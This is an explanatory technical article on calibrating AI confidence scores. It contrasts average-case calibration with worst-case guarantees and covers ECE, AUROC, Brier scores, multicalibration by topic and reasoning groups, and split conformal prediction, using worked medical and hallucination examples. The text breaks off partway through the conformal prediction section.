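# Average-case calibration and worst-case guarantees in safety-critical uses of AI confidence

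## What calibration promises and what it averages over

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates the chance that an AI system's output is correct. A hospital can send a scan to a doctor when the classifier's score is low, and a company can let a software agent change a customer's record unsupervised when the score is high. Calibration is the usual test of whether people can trust the scores for such decisions. Scores are calibrated when 90% of all outputs with 90% confidence are correct, and the same match holds at every other confidence level.

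In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Rudner and Toner (2024) use eye scans to explain the benefit of calibration. If a calibrated classifier gives each scan in a batch an 80% probability of retinal disease, about eight in ten of those eyes are diseased. A doctor would probably order different tests for a patient with a 0.1% probability of disease than for one with a 30% probability, even though the classifier would label neither as likely diseased.

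Calibration is an average-case property, meaning that it describes what happens over many outputs from some population. A score can be perfectly calibrated even if all the errors occur where they do the most damage. Many safety claims need a worst-case guarantee, which covers every case in a stated set, including rare cases and cases that an adversary picks.

### Where the scores come from

Large language models (LLMs) write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This process doesn't produce the probability that the finished answer is true, so developers have to estimate it. Three methods are common.

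Token probability is the confidence score that takes the least extra computation. The model assigns a probability to every token it generates, and the developer averages these over the answer. The average measures how predictable the wording was, which is related to correctness but not the same. For a stated percentage, the developer asks the model to write down how likely its answer is to be right. A separate predictor is an additional model, usually small, trained on graded answers to estimate whether a new answer is correct. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, built one with 2,305 parameters that reads the LLM's internal state at the end of its answer.

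Stated percentages are an unreliable measure of a model's confidence. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small open Qwen2.5 models for a confidence between 0 and 100, and 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. They also let the models answer or pass on the same questions, with 1 point for a right answer, minus 2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. At 90% confidence, answering scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points on average, so a model trying to maximize its score should answer. But the models passed on 26.8% of the questions they had rated 90 or higher.

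### The average inside the definition

In symbols, a score is calibrated when

P(correct | score = p) = p

for every value p that the score takes. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, an article from the 2026 blog track of a large machine-learning conference, writes out what the left-hand side contains:

P(correct | score = p) = Σₓ P(correct | x) × P(x | score = p)

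Here x runs over the possible inputs. P(correct | x) is the chance of a correct output on one particular input, and P(x | score = p) is how common that input is among those with score p. Calibration constrains only the sum. A score of 0.5 is calibrated whether the system is right half the time on every input with that score or always right on half of those inputs and always wrong on the rest.

We usually can't measure whether P(correct | x) = p holds for each input separately, though that would be a natural requirement. As the post explains, checking this for a weather forecast would mean rewinding the same day many times and counting how often it rained.

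Calibration also depends on the population, because the weights P(x | score = p) change with the mix of inputs. Rudner and Toner give the example of a driverless car trained in San Francisco and then deployed in a Boston winter. The mix of road scenes changes, so a score that matched accuracy in San Francisco may not match it in Boston.

To measure calibration, researchers sort N outputs into bins by score, often ten or fifteen of them, and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

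ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

where nₘ is the number of outputs in bin m. Suppose 600 answers have an average score of 0.90 and 85% of them are right, while 400 answers have an average score of 0.60 and 65% of them are right. Both gaps are 0.05, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05. The single figure does not reveal that the system was overconfident on the larger group and underconfident on the smaller one. Nor does it register anything that cancels out inside a bin.

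### What calibration does deliver

Calibration is useful whenever a decision depends on averages. The ICLR post shows that a calibrated score lets an operator estimate average loss without knowing the correct answers. Let L(1, p) be the loss when an output with score p is correct and L(0, p) the loss when it is wrong. The expected loss on that output is then L(1, p) × p + L(0, p) × (1 − p), and the operator averages this over a sample of unlabelled inputs. For example, if an image classifier gives half its images a score of 0.6 and the other half 0.4, and the scores are calibrated, its accuracy is 50%.

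The same arithmetic gives thresholds for repeated decisions. Suppose acting on a wrong answer costs C and a human check costs r. Acting without a check at confidence p costs (1 − p) × C on average, which is less than r when p is above 1 − r/C. With C = 1 and r = 0.05, the operator should act on every answer that scores above 0.95. The post's example is a bank that refuses a loan when the probability of default makes the expected profit negative. If the probabilities are calibrated, the bank can set that cut-off in advance, without any repayment records. It will lend too little if they are too high and too much if they are too low.

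A bank makes thousands of loans and can absorb any one default, so it cares about the average. The formula also requires that the loss depend only on the score and on whether the output was correct, not on what the input was about.

### Ten thousand answers at 99% confidence

Suppose a medical question-answering system gives 10,000 answers, each with 99% confidence, and 100 of them are wrong. Its accuracy matches its confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated and its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Of the questions, 9,900 are routine and 100 are about whether two drugs interact dangerously. An error on a routine question has a loss of 1, and an error on a drug question has a loss of 10,000. The total loss can be anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 depending on which answers are wrong, but the ECE is zero in every case.

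| Where the 100 errors fall | Routine errors | Drug errors | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on routine questions | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Independently of the stakes (expected) | 99 | 1 | 10,099 |
| All on drug questions | 0 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The score and its ECE are the same in all three rows. An operator who relied on calibration would multiply the 1% error rate by the total at stake, 9,900 + 1,000,000 = 1,009,900, and expect a total cost of 10,099. That estimate is right only if errors and costs are uncorrelated. The actual total is N × (average error rate × average cost + the covariance of error and cost), and calibration gives no information about the covariance. In the worst row, the estimate is too low by a factor of 99.

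The example deliberately uses extreme clustering, but milder clustering also does a lot of harm. If ten of the hundred errors fell on drug questions, the loss would be 100,090, about ten times the estimate. Unusual drug combinations are plausibly both dangerous and thinly covered in training data, so it would not be surprising if errors were more common where they do more harm.

An operator who knows which questions concern drugs can avoid this problem. If a human check costs 0.05 and a wrong drug answer costs 10,000, the threshold for accepting a drug answer without a check is 1 − 0.05/10,000 = 0.999995. A score of 0.99 is far below that, so all 100 drug questions go to a pharmacist, at a total cost of 5. This works only because the operator has a list of dangerous topics, since the score is the same for every question. When the topic doesn't reveal the danger, the operator has only the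 score to rely on.

Confident errors like these do not violate calibration, since a score of 99% allows for one error in a hundred. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) audited models that return a choice and a probability instead of free text. One of them, Jev, made 6 errors among 819 Portuguese answers with confidence of 0.97 or more, and 5 among 862 English ones. These error rates, 0.7% and 0.6%, are well below the 3% that a score of 0.97 allows. The audit also quotes a vendor's caution that its rates "describe groups of predictions, not a guarantee about any single answer".

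### Discrimination

Identifying individual errors requires discrimination, a different property from calibration that describes how well a score separates correct outputs from wrong ones. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. In the medical example, every answer has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

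The ICLR post shows that the two properties are independent, using a classifier that is right on half of its images. A score of 0.5 for every image is calibrated but useless for choosing which images to send to an expert. Scores of 0.8 on the half where accuracy is 80% and 0.2 on the half where it is 20% are also calibrated, and an operator who keeps only the higher-scoring half raises accuracy to 80%. Overconfident scores of 0.9 on the better half and 0.7 on the worse half work equally well with a cut-off at 0.8, but the operator needs labelled examples to find that cut-off. An operator who took the scores literally and kept every image scored 0.7 or higher would still have 50% accuracy.

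Real scores show the same split. Alves and Vermeersch tested their scores on 10,705 answers from Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open LLM that was right 81% of the time. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.57. The trained predictor had a worse ECE, 0.22, but a better AUROC, 0.88. They then measured the share of answers that could be released without review using each score if the released answers had to be 95% accurate. The share was 62.1% with the predictor and zero with the stated confidence, so choosing the score with the lower ECE would have been a mistake for this task.

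Poor calibration is also the easier fault to fix. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to observed accuracy, cut the predictor's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 but left the order of the answers unchanged, and no rescaling of that kind can improve the order. The comparison used one small model and almost only reading-comprehension questions. On six unfamiliar datasets, the share of answers that the predictor could release at 95% accuracy fell to 20.7%. Alves and Vermeersch warn that their accuracy targets are population averages, which any individual answer may fail to meet.

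Discrimination can depend on whether confidence is measured before or after a model attempts a problem. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that, on mathematics problems, the confidence of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.50 before an attempt and 0.79 afterwards.

Even at an AUROC of 0.79, withholding low-scoring answers discards many correct ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, found that published AUROC values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.71 on a model that errs 25% of the time. Cutting errors to 5% by withholding low-scoring answers discarded 52% of the correct ones. The loss was about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more, which they say no current method reaches on knowledge-intensive questions. These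 results come from one simulated distribution of scores, so the exact percentages should not be taken as forecasts.

### The Brier score, and a recalibration that gained almost nothing

The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (scoreᵢ − outcomeᵢ)²

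A lower Brier score is better. Murphy's decomposition, from weather forecasting, splits it into reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Reliability is the squared gap between confidence score and accuracy, so it measures calibration error. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence score departs from overall accuracy, so it reflects discrimination. Uncertainty is b × (1 − b), where b is overall accuracy, and does not depend on the confidence scores. In the medical example, reliability and resolution are both zero, so the Brier score is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. This looks excellent, but it comes entirely from the high accuracy.

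Ghosh and colleagues applied the decomposition to 842 questions. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037, against 0.070 for a score based on agreement among ten sampled answers. But the agreement score had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it clustered near the models' overall accuracy.

Code generation provides an extreme example, and an automatic test suite can decide whether each program is correct. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) ran CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, an open code-writing model, on BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 Python tasks that use 139 libraries. Only 6.5% of the model's programs passed. Its average token probability was 0.956 on the failing programs and 0.943 on the passing ones, so it was slightly more confident when it was wrong. If that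 average is treated as the probability that a program passes, its Brier score is 0.856, close to the worst possible value of 1.

They then applied Platt scaling, fitting the curve on four fifths of the programs and testing it on the remaining fifth, in rotation. The Brier score fell about fourteenfold, to 0.061, but a constant score of 6.5% for every program would do about as well (0.065 × 0.935 ≈ 0.061). The Brier skill score, 1 − Brier / (b × (1 − b)), measures the gain over that constant, and it was about +0.001. Recalibration made the confidence scores roughly right on average, but they gave almost no information about which programs worked. When Rathnasuriya and Yang ranked the programs by token confidence, none of the most confident quarter passed their tests.

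A 6.5% pass rate is an unfavourable setting for confidence scores, which were more useful on easier tasks. On MBPP+, a set of introductory programming problems, the same model's most confident tenth of programs passed 65.8% of the time, against 46.0% overall. The four models in the study have seven or eight billion parameters each, and Rathnasuriya and Yang leave open whether larger commercial models behave the same way. For models of any size, though, a large fall in the Brier score after recalibration is not evidence of better discrimination until someone compares the score with that of a constant forecast.

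### Errors at extreme confidence

ECE has a further weakness, one that matters for safety even when discrimination is good. It weighs a gap of five percentage points equally wherever it occurs. At a score of 0.55, such a gap means that the system fails 50% of the time instead of 45%. At 0.95 it means failing 10% of the time instead of 5%, twice the failure rate that the score implied. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, therefore propose dividing each error by the failure probability that its score implied. Their Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR) is

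CSR = (1/N) Σ 1 / (1 − score), summed over the wrong outputs only.

Under perfect calibration, a fraction 1 − p of the outputs at score p are wrong. Each wrong output contributes 1/(1 − p), so the ratio is 1. A ratio of 10 means that we would expect errors like these from a calibrated dataset ten times as large.

A single wrong answer with a score of 0.999999 among 10,000 answers adds 1/(10,000 × 0.000001) = 100 to the ratio but at most 1/10,000 to ECE. The core of their proof is that, for any dataset with at least one error and any limit, some assignment of scores keeps ECE below 1/N and pushes the ratio above that limit, because the score on one wrong answer can be arbitrarily close to 1.

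The ratio comes with a risk probability, which uses the normal curve to convert the ratio's distance above 1, in standard deviations, into a percentage. A value of 95% means that calibrated scores would produce a ratio this high about one time in twenty. This is different from a 95% chance that the system is overconfident, although the name could be read that way. Martin-Maroto and colleagues pair the ratio with confidence-weighted accuracy, the share of all confidence that falls on correct outputs. If every output has the same score, confidence-weighted accuracy equals plain accuracy, which shows that the score adds nothing.

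They tried the metrics on fifteen classification datasets with XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. With raw scores, the ratio was more than three standard deviations above 1 on two datasets. After Platt scaling, this happened on none, but after isotonic regression, a popular recalibration method that fits a rising step function to the data, it happened on ten. Isotonic regression assigns a score of exactly 1 wherever the calibration sample contained no errors, so new errors at that score carry enormous weight. Recalibration can therefore create the overconfident errors that engineers most want to avoid.

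The proposal has limits that its inventors acknowledge. The ratio is numerically sensitive near a score of 1, and the risk probability relies on the assumption that deployment resembles the test data. The proposal also weights errors by confidence but not by stakes. In the medical example there are 100 errors at a score of 0.99, so the ratio is (1/10,000) × 100 × 100 = 1, the ideal value. Confidence-weighted accuracy is 99%, the same as plain accuracy. Both figures would be the same whether the 100 wrong answers were on routine questions or on drug interactions.

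### What a guarantee can hold for

Splitting the results by topic does expose the problem. Accuracy at 99% confidence is 100% on the routine questions and zero on the drug questions, so the score fails group calibration, which requires the match between confidence and accuracy within each named group. Multicalibration extends that demand to a large collection of possibly overlapping groups. Conformal prediction, which turns a score into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, averages over all inputs in its basic form, as plain calibration does. Other guarantees cover single inputs, or inputs that an opponent chooses. They differ in what they hold for:

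| The guarantee holds for | What it promises |
|---|---|
| The average input | Over the whole population, outputs with confidence p are correct a fraction p of the time. |
| Each named group | The same match holds within every listed group, such as drug questions. |
| Each input | The stated chance of error is right for this particular input. |
| Every small change to an input | No alteration within a set limit, such as slight noise on an image, changes the output. |
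| Every sequence of inputs | The error bound holds in whatever order inputs arrive, even if an opponent picks them. |
| Every plausible hypothesis | The action is acceptable under each account of the world that the evidence has not ruled out. |

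## Hallucination scores that are right overall and wrong by topic

Large language models sometimes write fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. A hallucination score is a confidence score that a company uses to flag or withhold doubtful answers. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, argue that ordinary calibration is too weak for this use. In their example, a language model is much more likely to be right about the capital of a US state than about academic citations on a theorem in functional analysis. But a score can be consistently too low for capitals and too high for citations and still be perfectly calibrated overall, because the two errors cancel.

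Suppose half of a service's answers are about capitals and half are citations, and every answer has a score of 0.80. If 98% of the capitals and 62% of the citations are right, overall accuracy is 80%, so the score is calibrated. But a user who asks for a citation gets a false one 38% of the time, almost twice the 20% that the score implies.

### Calibration within groups

Group calibration requires confidence to match accuracy inside each group on a list:

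P(correct | score = p, answer in group g) = p

for every listed group g and every score p. Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, extended this to large collections of groups that can overlap. They proposed it as a measure of fairness, to protect every subpopulation that some rule in a specified class can pick out. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) describes a medical case in which calibration error differed by race in systems that select high-risk patients for extra care. Hospitals that admit patients above a fixed score can then give some groups less access to care than others.

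The problem is difficult because the groups overlap. One question can be about mathematics and also need high-school knowledge, so correcting the scores for the first group changes scores in the second. If the groups were separate, a developer could split the data and calibrate each part separately.

To measure the error in a group, Detommaso and colleagues take the squared gap between score and accuracy at each score level and average it over the group's answers. They call the result the group average squared calibration error (gASCE). A score is α-approximately multicalibrated if

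share of answers in g × gASCE(g) < α

for every group g. In the example, the citations have a gASCE of (0.80 − 0.62)² = 0.0324 and make up half the answers. The product is 0.0162, so the score fails at α = 0.01. The square root of gASCE is in the same units as the score, and the figures below call it the typical gap. For the citations it is 18 percentage points.

### Finding a gap and closing it

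The standard algorithm starts from any existing score and a set of answers that people have labelled as right or wrong:

1. Round every score to a grid, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.
2. For each pair of a group and a score level, measure the gap between the score and the accuracy of those answers. Multiply the squared gap by the pair's share of all answers.
3. Take the pair with the largest product and shift its score to the observed accuracy, rounded to the grid.
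4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every group meets the limit α.

In the example, the algorithm lowers the scores for citations from 0.80 to 0.62 and raises the scores for capitals from 0.80 to 0.98. These groups don't overlap, so two shifts are enough. If the list also included questions from students, some of whom ask for citations, the shift to 0.62 could open a new gap in the student group, so the algorithm checks every group again after each shift.

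Roth proves in *Uncertain*, a draft textbook, that the process ends. When the algorithm moves the score for a set of answers to that set's accuracy, the Brier score falls by exactly the set's share of all answers times the squared gap between the old score and the accuracy. In the example, the Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.1438 and then to 0.1276. It can't go below zero, so the shifts must end if each one lowers it by at least some fixed amount.

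The grid guarantees that each shift lowers the Brier score by a minimum amount. While some group violates the limit, its share times its gASCE is more than α. A grid with steps of size α has 1/α + 1 levels, so at least one level contributes at least α / (1/α + 1) ≥ α²/2. Rounding the new score to the grid loses at most α²/4 of the improvement, so each shift lowers the Brier score by at least α²/4. Since the Brier score lies between 0 and 1, the algorithm stops after fewer than 4/α² shifts, or 40,000 for α = 0.01. Without the grid, shifts could keep creating new score levels with fewer and fewer answers in each, and progress would slow.

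Unlike Platt scaling, the shifts can also improve discrimination. In the example, every answer started with the same score, so the AUROC was 0.50. After the two shifts, the capitals ranked above the citations and the AUROC rose to 0.78.

### Making groups out of text

Data about patients or borrowers usually have columns such as age and sex that can define groups, but prompts have no such columns. Detommaso and colleagues group prompts in two ways. One is clustering, in which an encoder model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings have similar numbers. An algorithm then sorts the prompts into clusters using these numbers and the initial confidence score.

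For annotation, the language model answers yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it is about mathematics or whether it is ambiguous. People can read and extend a list of such questions more easily than a set of clusters. But annotation needs extra model calls for every prompt in deployment, and the accuracy of the labels depends on the model that produces them. With either method, the service must be able to assign a prompt to its groups before anyone knows whether the answer is right.

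### The 2024 results on exam and trivia questions

Detommaso and colleagues tested the approach with four language models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on six question-answering datasets. They used 80% of the questions to calibrate and the rest to test. For the initial score, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and compared the probabilities it gave to the two words.

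On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, the raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.305, worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get. The standard algorithm lowered it to 0.252. Detommaso and colleagues attributed the small gain to overfitting, because a group at one score level can contain very few labelled answers. Their improved version corrects larger sets, such as all of a group's answers below a certain score. It also fits a curve to each set instead of shifting its scores by a constant, and it stops when the Brier score on separate validation data no longer falls. This version lowered the average to 0.225.

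The table gives the typical gap in percentage points for four MMLU topics, averaged over the models. Histogram binning and the Platt-type curve do not use groups. The first replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin, and the second is a single curve fitted to all answers.

| Topic | Raw score | Histogram binning | Platt-type curve | Improved multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 42 | 27 | 15 | 14 |
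| Law | 36 | 22 | 10 | 9 |
| Medicine | 25 | 23 | 8 | 8 |
| Religion | 30 | 18 | 26 | 25 |

The improved algorithm far outperformed the raw scores, but a single curve with no group information did almost as well. The Brier scores on MMLU were also close, at 0.225 with groups and 0.228 without. Both left a gap of about 25 points on religion.

On MathQA, a set of mathematics word problems, nearly every method ended with a Brier score of 0.173 and correctly classified 77.8% of the answers as right or wrong. A constant forecast would do equally well, since 0.778 × 0.222 ≈ 0.173, so the corrections there apparently added no information about which answers were right. These results are fair evidence that the method works, but weak evidence that the groups themselves produced the gains.

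### Claims in generated biographies

Groups made a much larger difference in long-form text. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, asked two small open models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, to write biographies of 8,541 people who appeared in a dataset of real Google queries. A language model split each biography into single claims and judged whether each was true. Liu and Wu then formed 77 overlapping groups from the people's attributes in the Wikidata database, such as sex, using single attributes and pairs.

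One confidence score was the share of repeated biographies in which a claim appeared again. For Llama, Platt scaling reduced this score's overall squared calibration error to 0.00022, a typical gap of 1.5 points between confidence and accuracy. In the worst of the 77 groups the error was 0.058, about 263 times as large. The ratio exaggerates the difference because the errors are squared and the overall figure is tiny, but the group's typical gap of 24 points is still serious. For Mistral, the worst group's error was about 198 times the overall figure.

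The standard multicalibration algorithm cut the worst group's gap for Llama from 24 points to 12. A simpler method, logistic regression with one extra weight for each group, cut it to 8. The regression has a weaker guarantee, since it matches the average score to the accuracy in each group but not necessarily at every score level. It still beat the standard algorithm on the worst group for both models and all three confidence scores that Liu and Wu tried. One likely reason is that estimating one weight per group takes less data than estimating a correction for every score level in every group.

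By using the group information, the regression also lowered the error across all claims from 0.00022 to 0.00015. A language model supplied the labels, which is a weakness of the design. If it judged claims about obscure people less reliably, some of the differences between groups could come from errors in the labels.

### Groups made from the model's reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) found that this text reveals errors that grouping by topic hides. They first multicalibrated the scores of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on topics. For MMLU computer security questions with scores between 70% and 80%, the scores looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy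 of 74.7%.

Then they separated the answers by whether the model had seriously considered more than one option in its reasoning. The answers where it had were 50.0% accurate, with an average confidence of 75.6%. The other 53 answers were 90.6% accurate, with an average confidence of 76.4%. These percentages imply that the less accurate set had 34 answers, 17 of them right. With so few answers, the 50% could easily be off by 17 points, but even 67% is well below the average confidence.

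To use this information, Fedorova and colleagues wrote ten yes-or-no questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, corrects an earlier claim or checks a step independently. A larger open model, Gemma4-31B, answered them from the reasoning text, without seeing the original question or whether the answer was right. Fedorova and colleagues added the groups defined by these responses to the topic groups and ran the standard algorithm on both. The table shows Brier scores on test questions. The constant forecast's score is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), calculated from the accuracies they report.

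| Benchmark | Accuracy | Constant forecast | Calibrated without groups | Topic groups | Topic and reasoning groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 83.3% | 0.139 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 75.4% | 0.186 | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 62.0% | 0.236 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.163 |
| PopQA (factual questions about named entities) | 21.1% | 0.166 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.109 |

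On the two exam benchmarks, calibration without groups was barely better than giving every answer the same score. The reasoning groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with topic groups alone. Most of that gain must come from better discrimination, because calibration within topics changed little. The worst topic's error fell slightly on two benchmarks and rose on the other two.

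Reasoning groups improved calibration within topics even when the algorithm never saw the topics. On PopQA, calibration without groups left a typical gap of 66 points in the worst topic. Reasoning groups alone reduced the gap to 44 points, and topic groups reduced it to 30. Across six MMLU topics with initial scores above 90%, calibration without groups gave too much confidence to answers whose reasoning expressed uncertainty and too little to the rest, so the same correction helped in several topics at once.

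The gain did not depend on the large annotator. Adding reasoning groups produced by Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, to the topic groups still lowered the Brier score on all four benchmarks. So did adding groups based only on the length of the reasoning and the frequency of words like "perhaps" and "however". The method assumes only that features of the written reasoning correlate with errors, not that the reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer. All the main results come from a single small model, though, so they don't establish how large the gain would be for frontier systems.

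Adding groups can make a score worse. Fedorova and colleagues give an example with three equally common inputs. The chances of a correct answer are 1, 0 and 0.6, and the scores are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group contains the first two inputs, the algorithm corrects their scores to 1 and 0 and leaves the third at 0.2. If a second group contains all three inputs, the two inputs scored 0.2 have the largest product, so the algorithm moves both scores to their average accuracy of 0.8. All three scores are now 0.8, and with the example's α of 0.2, the algorithm stops there. The Brier score is 0.32, compared with 0.13 without the second group.

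### Errors in groups that nobody listed

Multicalibration covers only the groups it is given, which may not include their intersections. Suppose a service receives equal numbers of medical questions about children, medical questions about adults, non-medical questions about children and non-medical questions about adults, and gives every answer a score of 0.75. Accuracy is 50% on medical questions about children and non-medical questions about adults, and 100% on the other two kinds. Medical questions, non-medical questions, questions about children and questions about adults each average 75% accuracy, so the score is calibrated on all four groups, but a parent who asks a medical question about a child gets a wrong answer half the time.

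The obvious remedy is to list the intersections too, as Liu and Wu did with pairs of attributes, but the number of groups grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no questions define 59,048 groups if each question can require a yes, require a no or be left out.

A developer could also easily overlook differences between languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) measured four confidence scores on mathematics problems in several languages, and the calibration error of three of them varied widely by language. The fourth score, which asks the model whether its answer is correct, had an error of roughly 10% to 17% in every language. The paper attributes this to the wording of the question, which was always in English and dominated the probabilities. Similar errors across languages would therefore not be good evidence that this type of score responds properly to the content of the answers. Detommaso and colleagues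 and Fedorova and colleagues both started from this type of score.

The guarantee also holds only for prompts that resemble the labelled ones. Fedorova and colleagues calibrated on one benchmark and tested on another. Correcting MMLU scores with adjustments learned from PopQA worsened the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.432 with topic groups, and to 0.269 with both topic and reasoning groups. The model is right four times as often on MMLU as on PopQA, so corrections that suited PopQA probably pushed the scores far too low. Adding reasoning groups to topic groups improved the result in all twelve combinations of benchmarks. Detommaso and colleagues add that their guarantees do not hold for prompts written by an adversary.

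### The data cost of small groups

A developer who has listed the right groups still needs labelled answers from each one. Suppose the developer has 10,000 randomly chosen labelled answers, and 90% of those from a given group are right. The table shows the margin of error for that group's accuracy at 95% confidence, and how many random answers someone would have to label to reduce the margin to 2 points.

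| Group's share of all answers | Labelled answers in the group | Range for the true accuracy | Total labels for ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 88% to 92% | about 8,600 |
| 1% | 100 | 84% to 96% | about 86,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 55% to almost 100% | about 860,000 |

Even if all 100 answers in a 1% group were right, the zero-failure bound would still allow an error rate of about 3%. These figures treat the group as a whole, but multicalibration requires scores to match outcomes at each score level. If the 100 answers were spread evenly over ten score levels, each correction would rest on only ten answers.

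Searching for the largest gap makes the problem worse. With 77 groups and ten score levels, the algorithm has 770 pairs to check. About 38 of them would show a gap outside the 95% margin even if the score were perfectly calibrated, and the algorithm would start by adjusting for the largest of these chance gaps. Detommaso and colleagues tried to prevent this overfitting with larger sets and early stopping.

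Roth derives a bound that holds for any data distribution. With 95% probability, the accuracy that a developer measures for one group at one score level is within

5 × √(3 ln(80) / k)

of the true value, where k is the number of labelled answers expected there. For k = 100 this is 1.8, which is useless because accuracy can only vary between 0 and 1. The bound falls to 0.06 only when k reaches about 91,000. It is deliberately conservative, and an ordinary estimate gives the same 6 points with 100 answers for a group chosen in advance. But anyone who cites the theorem in support of a safety claim needs the larger number.

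The definition of approximate multicalibration also allows large errors in small groups, because it multiplies each group's error by the group's share of the answers. For a group with 1% of the answers and α = 0.01, gASCE only has to be below 1, which is true of practically any score. Limiting the typical gap in that group to 5 points would take α = 0.000025, which requires a grid of 40,000 score levels and raises the proof's limit on the number of shifts to 6.4 billion. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), the preprint of Hebert-Johnson and colleagues' paper, states its main result for collections of large subsets.

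The same limit applies to audits. Fedorova and colleagues excluded groups with less than 1% of the calibration data from their topic audit, which removed three of the 37 PopQA groups. The smallest remaining groups would have about 40 test answers each. If 40 answers from a perfectly calibrated score were spread over ten levels, chance alone would produce a gASCE of about 0.04. The worst MMLU topic after multicalibration had a gASCE of 0.031, so we can't tell whether any real error was left there.

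A developer can avoid much of this labelling by deliberately sampling a known group. For a group that makes up 0.1% of answers, about 860 labelled answers from the group would give its accuracy to within 2 points, while random sampling would require about 860,000. The developer then has to reweight the answers so that the group does not count too heavily in overall figures. This works well for drug interactions or another danger that someone has already identified, but it does not help with groups that no one has identified.

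### From groups to single answers

Calibrating a score on finer groups brings it closer to the true probability for each input. The best single score for all 87 computer-security answers, 74.7%, gives a Brier score of 0.189. Separate scores of 50.0% for the 34 uncertain answers and 90.6% for the other 53 would lower it to 0.150. The Brier score would fall further if another feature divided the uncertain answers into mostly right and mostly wrong ones. In the limit, every input is its own group, and the only score calibrated on all the groups is P(correct | x), the true chance of a correct output for each input x.

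A list of real prompts can't support calibration for groups of a single input, because most prompts occur once and each group would have one labelled answer or none. Where there is a label, the algorithm would set the score to 1 or 0 to match it, memorizing the labels and learning nothing about new prompts. Detommaso and colleagues note that the per-input probability generally can't be learned without seeing every possible input. A similar result rules out useful conformal coverage for each input unless one makes assumptions about the data.

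When a language model's prompt and answer are both fixed, the answer is usually either right or wrong, so the true per-input probability is 1 or 0. A score that matched this probability for every input would be a perfect fact-checker. Practical scores can be calibrated only over groups of inputs, and the number of labelled answers limits how fine those groups can be.

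## Factuality filters for long answers and the limits of a 90% guarantee

A calibrated score for each claim doesn't show whether a long answer is reliable as a whole. If a biography contains 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole biography is right only 36% of the time. A factuality filter deletes doubtful claims so that the remaining claims are all true with a probability the operator chooses, such as 90%. This guarantee provably holds for any language model and any confidence score. But it is an average over prompts, and mathematicians have proved that it can't be turned into a useful guarantee for every single prompt without further assumptions.

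### Split conformal prediction

The filter rests on conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the 1990s. It turns any score into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The simplest version is split conformal prediction. For a multiple-choice exam and a target of 90%, so that the allowed error rate α is 0.1, it works like this:

1. Choose a score that is high when an option fits the question badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the option.
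2. Collect a calibration set of n questions with known answers that played no part in training the model, and compute the score of the right option for each.
3. Sort the n scores and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. This is the conformal quantile. With 99 questions, it is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new question, return every option with a score no higher than the quantile.

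If the quantile is 0.85, the set contains every option that the model gives a probability of at least 15%. The set may contain one option for an easy question and three or four for a hard one.

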